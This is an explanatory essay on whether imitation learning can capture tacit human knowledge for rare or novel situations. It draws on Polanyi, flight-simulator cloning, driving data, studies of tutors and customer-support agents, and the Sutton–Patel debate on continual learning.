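# Whether imitation learning can capture tacit human knowledge for unusual situations

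## Tacit knowledge, instinct and learning by imitation

Imitation learning trains a machine to act as a demonstrator did, using records of the demonstrator's behaviour. The demonstrator is usually a person but can be another program. Engineers have applied the method to robots, driverless cars, video games and medical treatment decisions, and the first stage of training a large language model is also a form of it. Because the machine learns from records, such as logs of a person driving, nobody has to write the skill down. This makes imitation an obvious candidate for capturing skills that people have but cannot explain. But people also use those skills in situations they have never met before, which are rare in logs of ordinary behaviour. How well imitation learning can handle such situations is disputed.

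### An officer at a red light

A driver comes to a red light at a junction. A police officer standing in the road looks at her and waves her through, and she goes. Most drivers manage this the first time it happens, perhaps after a moment's hesitation.

Part of what she knows is published, and a beginner could learn it in an evening. California's vehicle code, as FindLaw prints it, requires drivers to obey the signal unless a police or traffic officer directs otherwise, or unless they must disobey it to avoid a collision or in some other emergency. The British government's page *Signals by authorised persons* lists three police arm signals for "stop", which differ by the direction the traffic is coming from, and three for beckoning traffic on.

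The rest is harder to list. The driver has to see that the figure in the road is an officer, that the wave is for her and not for the van in the next lane, and that the cross traffic has stopped. She has to decide how fast to pass someone standing a metre from her door. If a lorry is coming from the side, she will stay where she is even if the officer is waving her on. The code's exception for collisions and emergencies covers disobeying the light, so it doesn't help her decide when to ignore an officer's wave.

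Machines have trouble even interpreting gestures. In *Can Vision-Language Models Understand and Interpret Dynamic Gestures from Pedestrians?*, Bossen, Møgelmose and Greer (2025) tested how well models that take in images and produce text could describe and classify traffic gestures with no special training for the task. Some models could interpret some gestures, but none was accurate enough to trust. *Looking and Listening Inside and Outside* (2026), which also reports pilot tests of this sort, describes the classification task as matching each gesture to a fixed set of traffic commands, so the models were unreliable even when choosing from a list. Newer models may well do better.

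*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of clips from the robotaxi company Waymo that gives a fair idea of the data used to train a machine on recorded driving. Each training clip contains video from eight cameras around the car, the car's path over the past four seconds, its speed and acceleration, a route command (straight on, left or right), and the path the car took over the next five seconds. A clip from the officer's junction would therefore show a red light and a figure with a moving arm, followed by the car's path across the junction. It would not record that the driver went because of the arm, and thousands of other clips show a car standing still at a red light.

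### Knowing more than one can tell

The philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the name "tacit knowledge" to knowledge that a person uses but cannot fully state. His book *The Tacit Dimension* (1966, reissued in 2009) starts from "the fact that we can know more than we can tell". Explicit knowledge, by contrast, is knowledge a person can write down and pass on as facts, rules or steps.

Polanyi's standard example of tacit knowledge is riding a bicycle. In *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, Polanyi (1966) explains that to stay upright, a rider who tips by an angle α while moving at speed v must steer into a curve on the side of the tilt, with a radius r ∝ v²/α. Nobody learns to ride by memorizing this rule. Most people who ride well have never heard of it, and some are quite mistaken about how they do it.

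"Cannot tell" applies to the rider, since someone else has stated the formula. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, concedes that motion studies can identify some of the muscular acts in a skill, but points out that the rider could perform and coordinate those acts before anyone had studied them. "Tacit" therefore describes what a particular person can state, and leaves open whether a scientist might one day state more.

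He also answers the objection that teachers pass on skills all the time and so must be able to put them into words. He replies that instruction leaves a gap which the pupil closes by his own effort, and that in closing it the pupil discovers what the teacher could not say. Human pupils do acquire tacit knowledge from examples, so the transfer is possible in principle. But they also have instruction, practice and correction, while a machine trained by imitation may have only the examples.

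In another of Polanyi's examples, someone who has learned a driving manual by heart still has to find the pedals, try the operations and connect the words to the car. By the time he can drive, the text has receded to the back of his mind. Polanyi concluded that all explicit knowledge rests on tacit knowledge. Philosophers need not accept all of this strong thesis to grant its modest part, that a rule does not supply the skill of applying it.

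### Where the driver's competence comes from

Whether a person can state a piece of knowledge is a separate question from how she acquired it. The driver at the junction draws on knowledge from at least three sources.

Instinct covers any response, goal or learning bias that develops because of evolution rather than teaching. The driver's flinch when a large object rushes at her is probably instinctive, and so is her wish not to be hurt. Personal experience covers what she has learned from years in traffic and from a lifetime among people who wave at one another. Stated rules are what she read in the handbook or heard from an instructor.

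People can report only some of what they learn from experience. Polanyi describes an experiment in which the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary briefly showed people a series of nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon showed signs of expecting the shock when a shock syllable appeared, but when questioned, they could not say which syllables those were. Another psychologist, Eriksen, disputed the finding for some years and then, by Polanyi's account, confirmed it in 1960.

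A driving log records the combined effect of the three sources. It shows the car's path through a junction, but not which part of that path came from the handbook and which came from learning to read faces in childhood. Some of a driver's responses may not appear in the log for years, such as an inborn reaction to a falling object, which affects the driving only when something falls.

### How behavioural cloning works

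*Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) defines imitation learning as acquiring a policy from data on an expert's behaviour. A policy is the rule, now usually a neural network, that a machine uses to choose an action in each situation. The simplest method, behavioural cloning, dates from the late 1980s, when a system called ALVINN turned camera images directly into driving commands.

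Engineers first record an expert doing the task. Each recorded run is called a demonstration, and they split it into pairs of a situation and the action the expert took in it. For a car, the situation might be the camera images and current speed, and the action might be the movement of the wheel and pedals. The engineers then combine the pairs from every demonstration into one dataset.

Next they fit the policy. The network takes in a situation and puts out a probability for each possible action. Training adjusts the network so that the actions the expert really took receive as much probability as possible:

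$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi_{\theta}(a \mid s)\big]$$

Here s is a situation, a is the action the expert took in it, and 𝒟 is the dataset of recorded pairs. The adjustable numbers in the policy network are θ, π_θ(a | s) is the probability the policy gives to action a in situation s, and 𝔼 is the average over the recorded pairs. The logarithm turns a product of many probabilities into a sum and heavily penalises the policy for giving a very low probability to an action the expert took. *LM-GRASP* (2026), a paper that applies cloning to scheduling problems, writes the same formula with a minus sign, as a loss to minimise.

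Suppose a dataset holds 1,000 red lights. At 999 of them the driver stops, and at one an officer waves her on. A policy that ignores the officer does best by giving "go" a probability of 0.001 at every red light. Its average loss is then about 0.008 per pair (in natural logarithms), compared with 0.69 for a policy that tosses a coin at every light. Taking the officer into account could reduce the loss by at most 0.008. The formula weights every pair equally and has no term for how much harm a mistake at that one light would do.

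Then the engineers run the policy. The car feeds it the current situation, carries out the action it chooses, and feeds it the new situation. The network's numbers, called parameters, normally stay fixed throughout. *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), distinguishes between changing a robot's next action, which fresh observations can do, and changing its parameters, which takes further training. A cloned driver that meets its first waving officer on Monday has the same network on Tuesday, unless somebody retrains it. People, by contrast, learn from experience while they work and retain what they learn, which researchers call continual learning.

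### Text as a record of behaviour

Training a language model on human text is the same operation. The model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) explicitly treats such a model as a policy, with the text so far as the situation and the next token as the action. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) writes the training objective as a sum, over every token in the corpus, of the logarithm of the model's probability for that token given the preceding ones. If s is the text so far and a is the next token, this is the cloning formula with a sum instead of an average.

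The demonstrator is whoever wrote the text. After "The quick brown fox" a writer put "jumps", so training raises the probability of "jumps". *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) gives this example and adds that supervised fine-tuning, a later stage on a smaller and better set of texts, does exactly the same thing. Developers commonly then move beyond imitation to reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error that makes actions more likely when they lead to higher reward.

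Text leaves out different things than a driving log does. A driver who writes "the officer waved me through" records her skill at writing sentences, but leaves out the angle of the officer's arm and whatever cues she used to tell that the wave was meant for her.

### When a policy leaves familiar ground

A cloned policy is most reliable in situations like those in its dataset. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it meets in use. The obvious cause is a change in the world, such as when a self-driving car goes to a city with different road markings, or snow covers the markings it was trained on.

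The policy can also cause the shift itself. Suppose a car driven by a cloned policy drifts slightly towards the kerb. Careful human drivers seldom drift that far, so the dataset has few examples of how to steer back. The policy is then more likely to err again, and the next error takes the car into an even less familiar situation. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis count this process, called compounding error, among the main weaknesses of behavioural cloning, and theorists have worked out how fast it can grow with the length of a task. Language models are also prone to it. In training they predict the next token of somebody else's text, but in use, as *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) explains, they continue from their own output, including any mistakes.

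The two causes can make each other worse. A car trained by behavioural cloning that only partly recognises the officer's wave might start across the junction, then brake for the red light and stop in the middle, where no driver in the dataset ever stopped.

### Three kinds of unusual situation

"Unusual" covers cases that make very different demands on a learner.

Some situations are rare but recorded. In a Californian traffic break, for example, highway patrol cars weave slowly across all the lanes with their lights on to hold traffic back. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*, recalls that his first one confused him, but he still slowed down and stayed behind it. In November 2026 a driverless Waymo tried to get past one on Interstate 280 until officers blocked its way, according to Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to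 pass CHP traffic break*. Later that month the company issued a recall that covered closed freeway lanes and manually controlled intersections. The incident alone does not show that imitation was at fault, since a robotaxi's behaviour need not come from cloning. Rarity also depends on whose experience one counts, since a traffic break was new to Hogan but a large archive of Californian driving could easily contain many. The issue is then whether the archive holds enough examples and whether training gives them enough weight. Such examples can be very scarce. When Xu and colleagues searched about 6.4 million miles of driving logs for difficult and uncommon scenes, an automatic filter kept 6,888 miles, and human checking reduced the share to roughly 0.03 per cent.

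Other situations are new combinations of familiar parts. *Looking and Listening Inside and Outside* describes an intersection blocked by emergency crews, where someone directing traffic sends cars along the wrong side of the road. The dataset may contain many examples of emergency vehicles, hand signals and oncoming lanes but no clip with all three. Handling such a situation depends more on whether the learner has learned the parts separately, so that it can combine them in a way no demonstrator did.

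A few situations are new in kind. Police1 notes that driverless cars stopped at dead traffic lights and in the middle of intersections during a large power cut in San Francisco in 2025. A human driver behind one of them faced a new kind of obstacle, a working car with nobody inside to wave at, wait for or shout at. Driving logs from before such cars existed could not contain the right response. The line between a new kind of situation and a new combination of familiar things is blurred, because one could call this a stalled car plus an empty seat. But the human driver cannot resolve it in the usual way, by dealing with the other driver, and has to work out something else on the spot.

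### The four main views

Some argue that demonstrations contain the knowledge experts cannot put into words, so a machine trained on enough of them will acquire the skill as well as the behaviour and can use it in unfamiliar cases. Others accept that imitation copies what people do but deny that it copies their ability to learn, which people rely on when a situation is really new. A third view is that some skill depends on having a body or belonging to a community, and cannot be learned from any record of behaviour. A fourth is that imitation can produce a reasonable first policy, but the machine must learn the rest through practice.

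## The view that demonstrations carry what experts cannot say

Tacit knowledge affects what people do. If a driver's sense of whom an officer is waving at never changed how she drove, nobody would count it as part of her skill. The optimistic view of imitation learning holds that a large enough record of behaviour therefore contains traces of this knowledge, and that a machine reproducing the record closely enough must have acquired something with the same function.

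A record of Polanyi's cyclist might contain a rule that the rider could not have stated. Suppose a sensor on the bicycle logs the tilt α, the speed v and the radius r of the curve that the rider steers. From a few hundred rows of the log, a curve-fitting program could find the relation r ∝ v²/α, which would also hold at speeds that the log doesn't cover. At twice the speed and the same tilt, for instance, the curve needs four times the radius. This works only if the program finds that formula rather than another curve that passes through the same points.

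People who hold this view do not need the machine to work as a person does. If an autopilot trained to copy a pilot lands the plane, it doesn't matter to them whether anything inside it resembles the pilot's thinking.

### Asking experts for their rules

Engineers first tried to capture specialists' knowledge by interviewing them. In the 1980s they built expert systems, programs made of hundreds or thousands of if-then rules drawn from those interviews. Brynjolfsson and Li (2024) write in *The Economics of Generative AI* that these programs helped to diagnose diseases and recommend loans but had limited commercial success.

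*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure for getting rules from experts. An interviewer questions the expert or asks her to think aloud while she works, and somebody then turns the transcript into a decision tree, a set of if-then rules or a diagram of linked concepts. The interview depends on the expert's ability to put her reasoning into words, which is the difficulty Polanyi identified. Turning the transcript into rules takes so much labour that an organisation can do it for only a small part of what its people know, and the result may be out of date by the time anyone reads it.

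An interviewer would have similar trouble with the driver at the junction. She can say that she ignores a red light when an officer waves her through. If asked how she knows the wave is for her, she might say that he was looking at her. But she probably couldn't explain how she could tell that he was looking at her and not at the van, and a program with a camera would still need a way to tell.

Expert systems may have disappointed their buyers for other reasons too, but the trouble with interviews gave researchers a good reason to try inferring the rules from experts' behaviour.

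### Pilots in a flight simulator

In an early attempt, Sammut, Hurst and colleagues (1992) logged people's actions in a flight simulator and had a program derive an autopilot from the logs, as reported in *Learning to Fly*. *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001) describes the method.

Three people each flew the same flight plan 30 times in a simulator. They took off, climbed to 2,000 feet, flew straight, turned right, turned back left towards the runway, lined up, descended and landed. Whenever a pilot moved a control, the simulator recorded the action along with the plane's speed, height, heading and so on. Each flight produced up to 1,000 records, and there were about 90,000 in total.

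A program called C4.5 then turned the records into decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no questions that end in an action. It worked on each pilot's log separately, because people fly the same plan in different ways. Each autopilot had 28 trees, one for each of four controls in each of seven stages of the flight. One pilot's very short take-off rule for the elevator, which raises and lowers the nose, was to pull back hard if the plane was moving and the nose was still below a certain angle.

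The turns are better evidence for the optimistic view. To turn sharply, a pilot has to bank the plane and pull back on the stick at the same time, in the right proportion. C4.5 learned a rule for banking and a rule for the elevator, with no link between them. But the elevator rule depended on the plane's tilt, so once the banking rule tilted the plane, the elevator rule pulled back, and pulled harder as the tilt grew. The autopilot made a coordinated turn although nobody had specified how to coordinate one.

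The learned autopilot also flew more smoothly than the human pilots whose flights it was trained on. Pilots make slips and then correct them, but C4.5 prunes branches of a decision tree that too few examples support, and this removed the slips. Researchers welcomed this "clean-up effect". In unusual situations it can also do harm, because pruning may remove a correct response to a rare fault if that response appears only once in the examples.

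The researchers supplied a good deal of explicit knowledge themselves. They told the pilots what the stages were, divided the logs by stage, and wrote the code that decided when one stage ended and the next began. They also had to guess what the pilots were reacting to. A pilot takes at least a second to respond to a sudden event, and often acts on where she expects the plane to be a little later. Bain and Sammut concede that there was no way to know the actual stimulus, so the researchers estimated it by pairing each action with the plane's state a fixed time earlier.

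The autopilots could fly the plan they had learned, but this involved no unusual situations. Bain and Sammut report that when something happens outside the range of the training data, "the clone can fail entirely". They attribute this to the clone's lack of any representation of goals. It has learned which action goes with which situation, but not what the action is meant to achieve, so it cannot look for another way to achieve it.

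Researchers tried several ways to repair this. In 1995 Stirling developed a method that used experts' answers to an easier question, which was how strongly each control affected each goal on a scale from 0 to 1. A program used those numbers to plan for every combination of small and large deviations, including cases where one or more controls had failed, and C4.5 compressed the plans into rules. The method worked on a simulated steel mill and on the same flight simulator. It could prepare for a failure that no pilot had demonstrated, because an expert had described what the controls did.

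Isaac and Sammut, in *Goal-Directed Learning to Fly* (2003), had a machine learn both the goals a pilot sets and the skill of reaching them. It could then reuse the manoeuvres it had learned on a flight path that also included new ones. This is early evidence that imitation can handle a new combination of familiar parts, at least in a simulator and after researchers had built the distinction between goals and skill into the learner.

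Bratko (1997) hoped this work would go beyond autopilots to capture the skill of exceptional operators and pass it on to less gifted ones. Bratko argued that this required understanding the operator's strategy in terms of goals, plans and causes. By that standard, a clone that performs well but does not make the strategy clear is only a partial success.

### Polanyi's paradox in economics

Economists took up the question to learn which jobs machines could do. In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014), David Autor called the fact that people know more than they can tell "Polanyi's paradox", and used it to explain why some work had resisted computers. Programmers cannot write out a procedure that nobody can state. Machines could therefore take over bookkeeping early, while people kept the tasks that need flexibility, judgement and common sense.

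Autor discussed two ways around the paradox, which Wladawsky-Berger (2014) summarises. One is to engineer the surroundings so that the machine needs less skill, as with the Kiva robots in Amazon's warehouses. At a road junction, this might mean giving the officer a transmitter that signals driverless cars to go, so that they don't have to recognise her arm movements. The other is machine learning, which Autor hoped would let a computer work out, from what people do, "the rules that we tacitly apply but do not explicitly understand".

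Autor was describing what computer scientists were trying to do, and he doubted it would go as well as they hoped. In the same paper he called the remaining challenges "immense". According to a commentary from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he accepted that progress had been rapid but was sceptical about the long-term potential of both approaches. He wrote the paper years before large language models came into general use, so his doubts are best judged against later experiments.

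### What a language model found in tutors' replies

If behaviour contains knowledge that experts cannot state, then guidance drawn from their behaviour should be better than guidance drawn from interviews with them. Cho and colleagues tested this with mathematics tutors. They included the tutors' replies in a prompt for GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI language model, which wrote out the steps that expert teachers seemed to follow. Behavioural cloning would instead train a network on the replies, so the experiment tests the premise of the optimistic view more directly than it tests cloning.

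The raw material was 700 real tutoring conversations with first- to fifth-grade children, which Wang and other researchers had collected earlier. Each excerpt ends with a pupil's mistake. In one, the tutor says that Mike has 4 cookies and eats 3, and the child answers that he has 10 left. The novice tutor called this a good try and awarded a point. An expert who later saw the exchange suggested drawing four cookies and erasing the three that Mike eats. The collection includes both a novice's and an expert's reply to each mistake.

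Wang's group had also interviewed four expert tutors at length and condensed their accounts into three steps: infer the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify the intention behind it. These steps represent what experts can say about their own skill.

GPT-4o read 320 of the conversations, as many as would fit in its prompt, and wrote its own steps. It could write any number of steps in one condition but had to write three in another, to match the experts' version. In a third condition, it wrote the steps without seeing any conversations, relying on what it had learned in training. The remaining two of the five conditions were the experts' own steps and no guidance.

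Cho and colleagues then tested the guidance in two studies. In the first, GPT-4o replied to mistakes in 122 conversations it had not read before. In the second, 456 people who had never tutored mathematics read one version of the guidance, or none, and each replied to five mistakes. GPT-4o rated every reply from 0 to 10 for usefulness and caring, and in the first study also for how human it sounded. The scores below are average ratings.

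| Guidance | GPT-4o's replies: gain over no guidance | Novices in the group | Novices' shortfall against experts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | – | 99 | 0.84 |
| Steps from interviews with experts | 0.47 | 87 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's steps, no conversations read | 0.43 | 85 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's steps from conversations, exactly three | 0.62 | 94 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o's steps from conversations, any number | 0.72 | 91 | −0.09 |

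The steps in the last row beat the experts' own steps in both studies, by about 0.25 points when GPT-4o wrote the replies (p = 0.004) and by about 0.52 when novices did (p < 0.01). Novices who had read these steps scored slightly above the experts, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for their shortfall runs from −0.78 to 0.61, so the study does not show that they were as good. Requiring exactly three steps made the guidance worse.

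GPT-4o rated its own replies and gave the best of them 0.675 points more than the experts' replies, so its ratings may be biased. To check them, Cho and colleagues asked eight people with an average of 35 months' experience tutoring mathematics to rate 40 replies without knowing where each came from. The rank correlation between their scores and GPT-4o's was 0.71 overall, where 1 would mean an identical ranking. It was 0.79 for caring but only 0.54 for usefulness. The main results also held when Grok 4 Fast, a model from another company, did the rating. No pupils took part, so nobody knows whether any of the replies would have helped a child learn.

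Most of the advantage over the experts' steps was in caring, and the difference in usefulness was not statistically significant in either study. GPT-4o's eight-step version told tutors to begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort and to finish with encouragement, and about 60 per cent of the replies from novices who read it opened with something like "Great job". Any teacher could have put that advice into words. The experts' three steps also included encouragement, but only as one item in a long list of possible strategies and intentions. Part of what GPT-4o gained from the conversations may therefore be emphasis that the interviews had lost, rather than knowledge the experts could not state.

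Another comparison gives Cho and colleagues stronger support. They replaced GPT-4o's steps with general advice on correcting students, taken from two college websites. The overall scores did not differ significantly, but the steps drawn from conversations scored 0.40 and 0.60 points higher on usefulness. So those steps contained something about teaching mathematics that general advice on being kind to students lacked. They also found that replies were near or below the experts' level when the steps were based on one to three conversations, but stayed above it when the steps were based on many more. They take this as a sign that the model was picking up patterns of decision-making and not just a tone of voice.

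When the newer models Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did all the work, the steps drawn from conversations still beat the experts' own steps, but they were no longer significantly different from the steps the same models wrote without reading any conversations. These models may have already learned from their training text what GPT-4o had to learn from the tutors. That would fit the optimistic view insofar as the text records what people do, but the text also includes teaching manuals, so the models could have learned the steps from people who stated them. Claude 3 Haiku, an older and weaker model, gained nothing from the conversations.

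The experiment provides very little evidence about unusual situations. Children make mistakes like the one about the cookies every day, and the 122 test conversations came from the same collection as the 320 given to GPT-4o. The test conversations were new examples of a familiar kind of case, so they fit none of the three kinds of unusual situation.

### Rare problems in customer support

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) comes closer, with data on 5,172 customer support agents at a firm that introduced an AI assistant in stages. This let the economists compare agents who already had the assistant with agents still waiting for it. Agents with access resolved 15 per cent more issues per hour on average.

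The gains went mainly to the less skilled. An earlier version of the paper, by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), put the average gain at 14 per cent and the gain for novices and low-skilled workers at 34 per cent. In the published version, weaker and newer agents improved in both speed and quality, while the most experienced and most skilled became slightly faster but their quality fell slightly. One would expect this if the assistant had absorbed the habits of good agents and was passing them on, and *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a later study of the Chinese company Alibaba, interprets the evidence the same way. The good agents would have had little left to gain, and nobody would have needed to interview them to capture their habits.

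In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, the economists list unfamiliar problems among the reasons why AI tools that do well in the laboratory might disappoint in real work. So they looked at how the gains varied with how common a customer's problem was. The gains were largest for "relatively rare problems", according to the summary on Brynjolfsson's page at Stanford. Another version of the abstract uses the more exact phrase "moderately rare", meaning problems that people have seldom dealt with but for which the system still has enough training data.

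The likely reason is that a firm's records hold far more experience than any one employee has, so a situation that is unusual for every employee can still be common in the data. Suppose a problem comes up once in 20,000 chats. An agent who handles 5,000 chats a year meets it about once every four years and will have forgotten what she did last time. If the firm has 5,000 such agents, its records gain 1,250 examples of the problem every year.

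This is the best evidence so far that imitation helps in situations that are rare but recorded, though the advantage depends on the system having enough examples. The result also comes from human agents working with a machine, who can ignore a bad suggestion. A driving system trained by imitation and operating alone has no such check.

The benefit also depends on the workplace. At Alibaba, *Generative AI in Action* found that an assistant improved how agents dealt with customers but not how well they resolved the underlying problem, and that it disrupted the work of the best agents. An assistant can evidently learn the manner of good service without learning how to solve the customer's problem. The tutoring experiment also suggests this, since its gains were clearest in caring.

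Ide (2026), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, starts from the opposite assumption about tacit knowledge. In his mathematical model of apprenticeship, outsiders can see how productive an expert is, but only novices who work beside her can acquire the knowledge behind it. Automating junior tasks can then slow economic growth even if the number of junior jobs stays the same, because it moves some novices from excellent mentors to worse ones. If Ide's assumption held strictly, no archive of an expert's work could replace working beside her. He does not test the assumption, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found signs that support agents learned from the assistant, which is some evidence against the strict form. But answering customers by text leaves an unusually complete record, much fuller than a surgeon's archive would be.

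### The argument from scale

If imitation works where there are enough examples, the obvious remedy for rare situations is more data. Suppose a police officer waves drivers through one in every 1,000 red lights. A log of 1,000 red lights would contain about one such case, and a policy can learn hardly anything general from one example. A log of ten million would contain about 10,000, with officers in different uniforms and weather, so the policy would have more to learn from even though these cases make up the same share of the data.

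Training a larger network for longer may also help. Common situations dominate early training, but once the policy has learned them, rare ones account for a growing share of the remaining error. Training may still end before the policy learns the rare ones.

Text is another source of information about rare events. People are more likely to write about the day an officer sent them the wrong way down a one-way street than about stopping at a red light. News reports, accident inquiries and online forums describe many odd cases, so unusual events may be more common in text than in life. Training data drawn from a large part of the internet probably includes descriptions of many situations that no single fleet of cars has recorded.

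A robot has to connect descriptions to movement. Gao and colleagues describe vision–language–action policies, which start with a network trained on images and text, then add training that turns its output into robot commands. Such a robot may recognise a colander from pictures and text even if nobody has demonstrated how to use one. The demonstrations need to supply only the movements, and they can come from many robots.

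The same reasoning leads people to expect that robots trained in many homes will work in homes they have never seen. If all the demonstrations come from one kitchen, a policy can learn to carry cups two metres to the left, because the sink is always there. Across a hundred kitchens that habit usually fails, and the policy does better by finding the sink. An unseen kitchen combines familiar parts in a new way, with a known kind of sink in an unknown place. Engineers can test this reasoning. If it is right, success in unseen homes should rise with the number of different homes in the training data, and more demonstrations from the same few homes should help much less.

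Gao and colleagues are cautious about how far this will go. They point out that recognising a new cup is not enough for a robot to grip it. A picture gives evidence of the cup's shape but may leave its weight and slipperiness uncertain, and text seldom mentions them. A network can learn useful things about handling objects from videos of people, but the robot still needs data from its own kind of body or a way to translate human movements into ones it can make. They warn that a skill learned under one set of conditions may fail when the task, the setting or the body changes, and in October 2026 they still counted generalisation among the field's fundamental challenges. Many robot builders therefore now combine imitation with practice.

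More data cannot include an event that has never happened, so the argument does not seem to cover situations that are new in kind. Its supporters can reply that hardly anything is new in every respect. A driver stuck behind an empty robotaxi already knows how to check her mirrors, reverse and go round. If a policy has learned each of these separately, it also has the skills it needs. Supporters then have to explain how the policy finds the right combination with no demonstration to copy. Isaac and Sammut's simulated aircraft could reuse its manoeuvres on a new route because it had learned goals as well as actions.

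## The view that imitation copies behaviour but not the ability to learn

Some researchers accept that a machine can copy much of what a person does, but deny that this gives it the person's ability to learn. They think this ability matters most in situations that are new in kind, because nobody has demonstrated what to do in them. A person can still try something and see what happens. The driver stuck behind an empty robotaxi might edge out to the left, see a cyclist coming, pull back and try the right. If she gets stuck behind another one, she will probably do better.

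### Sutton on goals and consequences

Richard Sutton, who invented several of the main methods of reinforcement learning and won the 2024 Turing Award, argued for this view in a September 2025 interview on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. He was talking about large language models, but most of what he said applies to any policy trained by cloning.

The cloning formula has no term for what happened after the demonstrator acted. If a driver in the logs misreads an officer's signal and crosses, forcing a lorry to brake hard, training raises the probability of crossing just as it would for a good action. A cloned car that makes the same mistake may slow down for the lorry, because drivers do, but nothing in the car marks the crossing as an error. Sutton argues that an imitator has no goal, and that without a goal there is no right or wrong thing to do.

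Patel suggested that a language model has a goal, which is to predict the next token. Sutton replied that a goal has to be about the world, and that predicting tokens doesn't change them. Bain and Sammut found a similar problem in their flight-simulator clones.

Reinforcement learning has a measure of how well things are going. In temporal-difference learning, one of Sutton's own methods, the learner keeps an estimate V(s) of how well things will turn out from situation s. After each action it compares that estimate with what it now sees:

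$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

Here r is the reward the learner has just received, s′ is the new situation, and γ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The learner makes its last action more likely if δ is positive, meaning that things are going better than expected, and less likely if δ is negative. In Sutton's chess example, taking a piece raises the player's estimated chance of winning, and this rise reinforces the move long before the game ends.

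The quantity δ is a precise form of surprise, and Sutton says that language models cannot be surprised. A model can generate text predicting a user's reply, but a different reply will not change the model. Patel objected that a model working on a mathematics problem sometimes identifies its approach as wrong and starts again. Sutton repeated that such models make no changes in response to what happens. He probably meant lasting changes, since he later said that in a continual learner new information "just goes into the weights", which are the adjustable numbers in a network (θ in the cloning formula). Otherwise, his claim is hard to reconcile with Patel's example.

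Sutton also thinks imitation plays almost no part in how animals learn. Babies wave their arms and move their eyes without anyone showing them how, and squirrels learn about their surroundings without being taught. Animals' rewards are roughly pleasure and the avoidance of pain, which evolution presumably supplied. Patel countered with the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's account of seal hunting in the Arctic, which takes so many steps that nobody could reason them all out, so the young have to copy their elders. Sutton agreed, but said such imitation was a small addition to trial and error. He cited no studies in the interview. The seal hunt suggests that what people learn by imitation may include much of the skilled work they would want a machine to do.

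His "big world hypothesis" bears more directly on unusual situations. He argues that the world is too large for anyone to teach a machine everything in advance, and that people become useful in a job by learning about their own small part of the world. The customer-support study found that a firm's records can cover problems that are rare for each employee. But no archive can cover the habits of the officer who started last week at the junction outside the driver's office. The driver will learn those habits by driving through the junction every morning.

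### Patel's reply

Patel answered at more length in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*. He grants that most of the computing used for a language model is for running it after training, when it learns nothing. But he thinks Sutton distinguishes too sharply between imitation and learning from consequences, because imitation can make learning from consequences feasible.

Trial and error works only if some trials succeed. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, with ten possible actions at each step and only one of them right. A machine that chooses at random will succeed about once in 10²⁰ attempts, so it will almost certainly never get a reward to learn from. If imitation has taught it to choose the right action 80 per cent of the time, it will succeed about once in 87 attempts. Patel points out that developers used reinforcement learning to train models that won gold at the International Mathematical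 Olympiad, and argues that this would not have worked if the models had not first learned by imitation.

He also uses the history of computer Go. AlphaGo started from records of human games, and its successor AlphaZero learned entirely by playing against itself. AlphaZero was the better player, but both were better than any human, so starting from imitation had not limited AlphaGo to human ability. Go makes both methods look better than they would elsewhere, because a program can play millions of games at no risk and the rules determine who won, neither of which is true for a car at a junction.

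Patel claims, less convincingly, that imitation is reinforcement learning with a very short horizon, in which the model guesses one token and is rewarded for accuracy. In imitation, however, the model's guess has no effect on the next token, which someone else has already written, whereas a reinforcement learner must deal with the consequences of its actions.

Patel concedes most of what Sutton says about continual learning. If a model is told only whether it succeeded, it learns about one bit from an attempt that may take tens of thousands of tokens, while an animal also learns from everything it sees along the way. Researchers have told him that the obvious remedy, training the model on everything it observes, works badly in its simplest form. He suggests letting a model decide when to train itself, but says he does not know how well this would work.

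Patel defends imitation as a starting point, but neither he nor Sutton thinks a machine trained only by imitation would keep learning the way people do.

### Byrnes on copying a learner

An obvious objection is that people's learning shows in what they do. A machine that imitates people closely enough should therefore imitate their learning too.

In a March 2026 essay, *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that imitation learning fails in practice to copy the ability to keep learning (Byrnes, 2026). His examples of continual learning are AlphaZero, programs that learned Atari games from nothing, and a person's brain over 20 years in a career. In each, a rule permanently changes the learner's weights, or whatever serves as weights in a brain, and later learning builds on earlier learning. He says remembering more facts isn't enough,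 and that no set of notes would let a 15-year-old do the work of a 35-year-old expert.

His argument starts from the fact that learning changes the demonstrator's brain. After a month of studying a new subject, she can do things she could not do before. The trained imitator has fixed weights, so anything it learns while running has to be in its activations, the temporary numbers that a network computes from its current input. To imitate her through that month, it must use activations alone to reproduce the effect of a long series of changes to her brain, each of which depended on the ones before.

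Byrnes illustrates this with a program that learns the Atari game Breakout by trial and error. An imitator watches it improve over a million rounds of training, and engineers then freeze the imitator's weights. He thinks it could copy the play it has seen. But if the original program went on learning for another ten million moves, it might discover strategies that appear nowhere in the record, and he does not expect the imitator to discover them too. Even a context window long enough to hold all ten million moves would not help, in his view. (The context window is the stretch of text or other input that a model can take in at once.)

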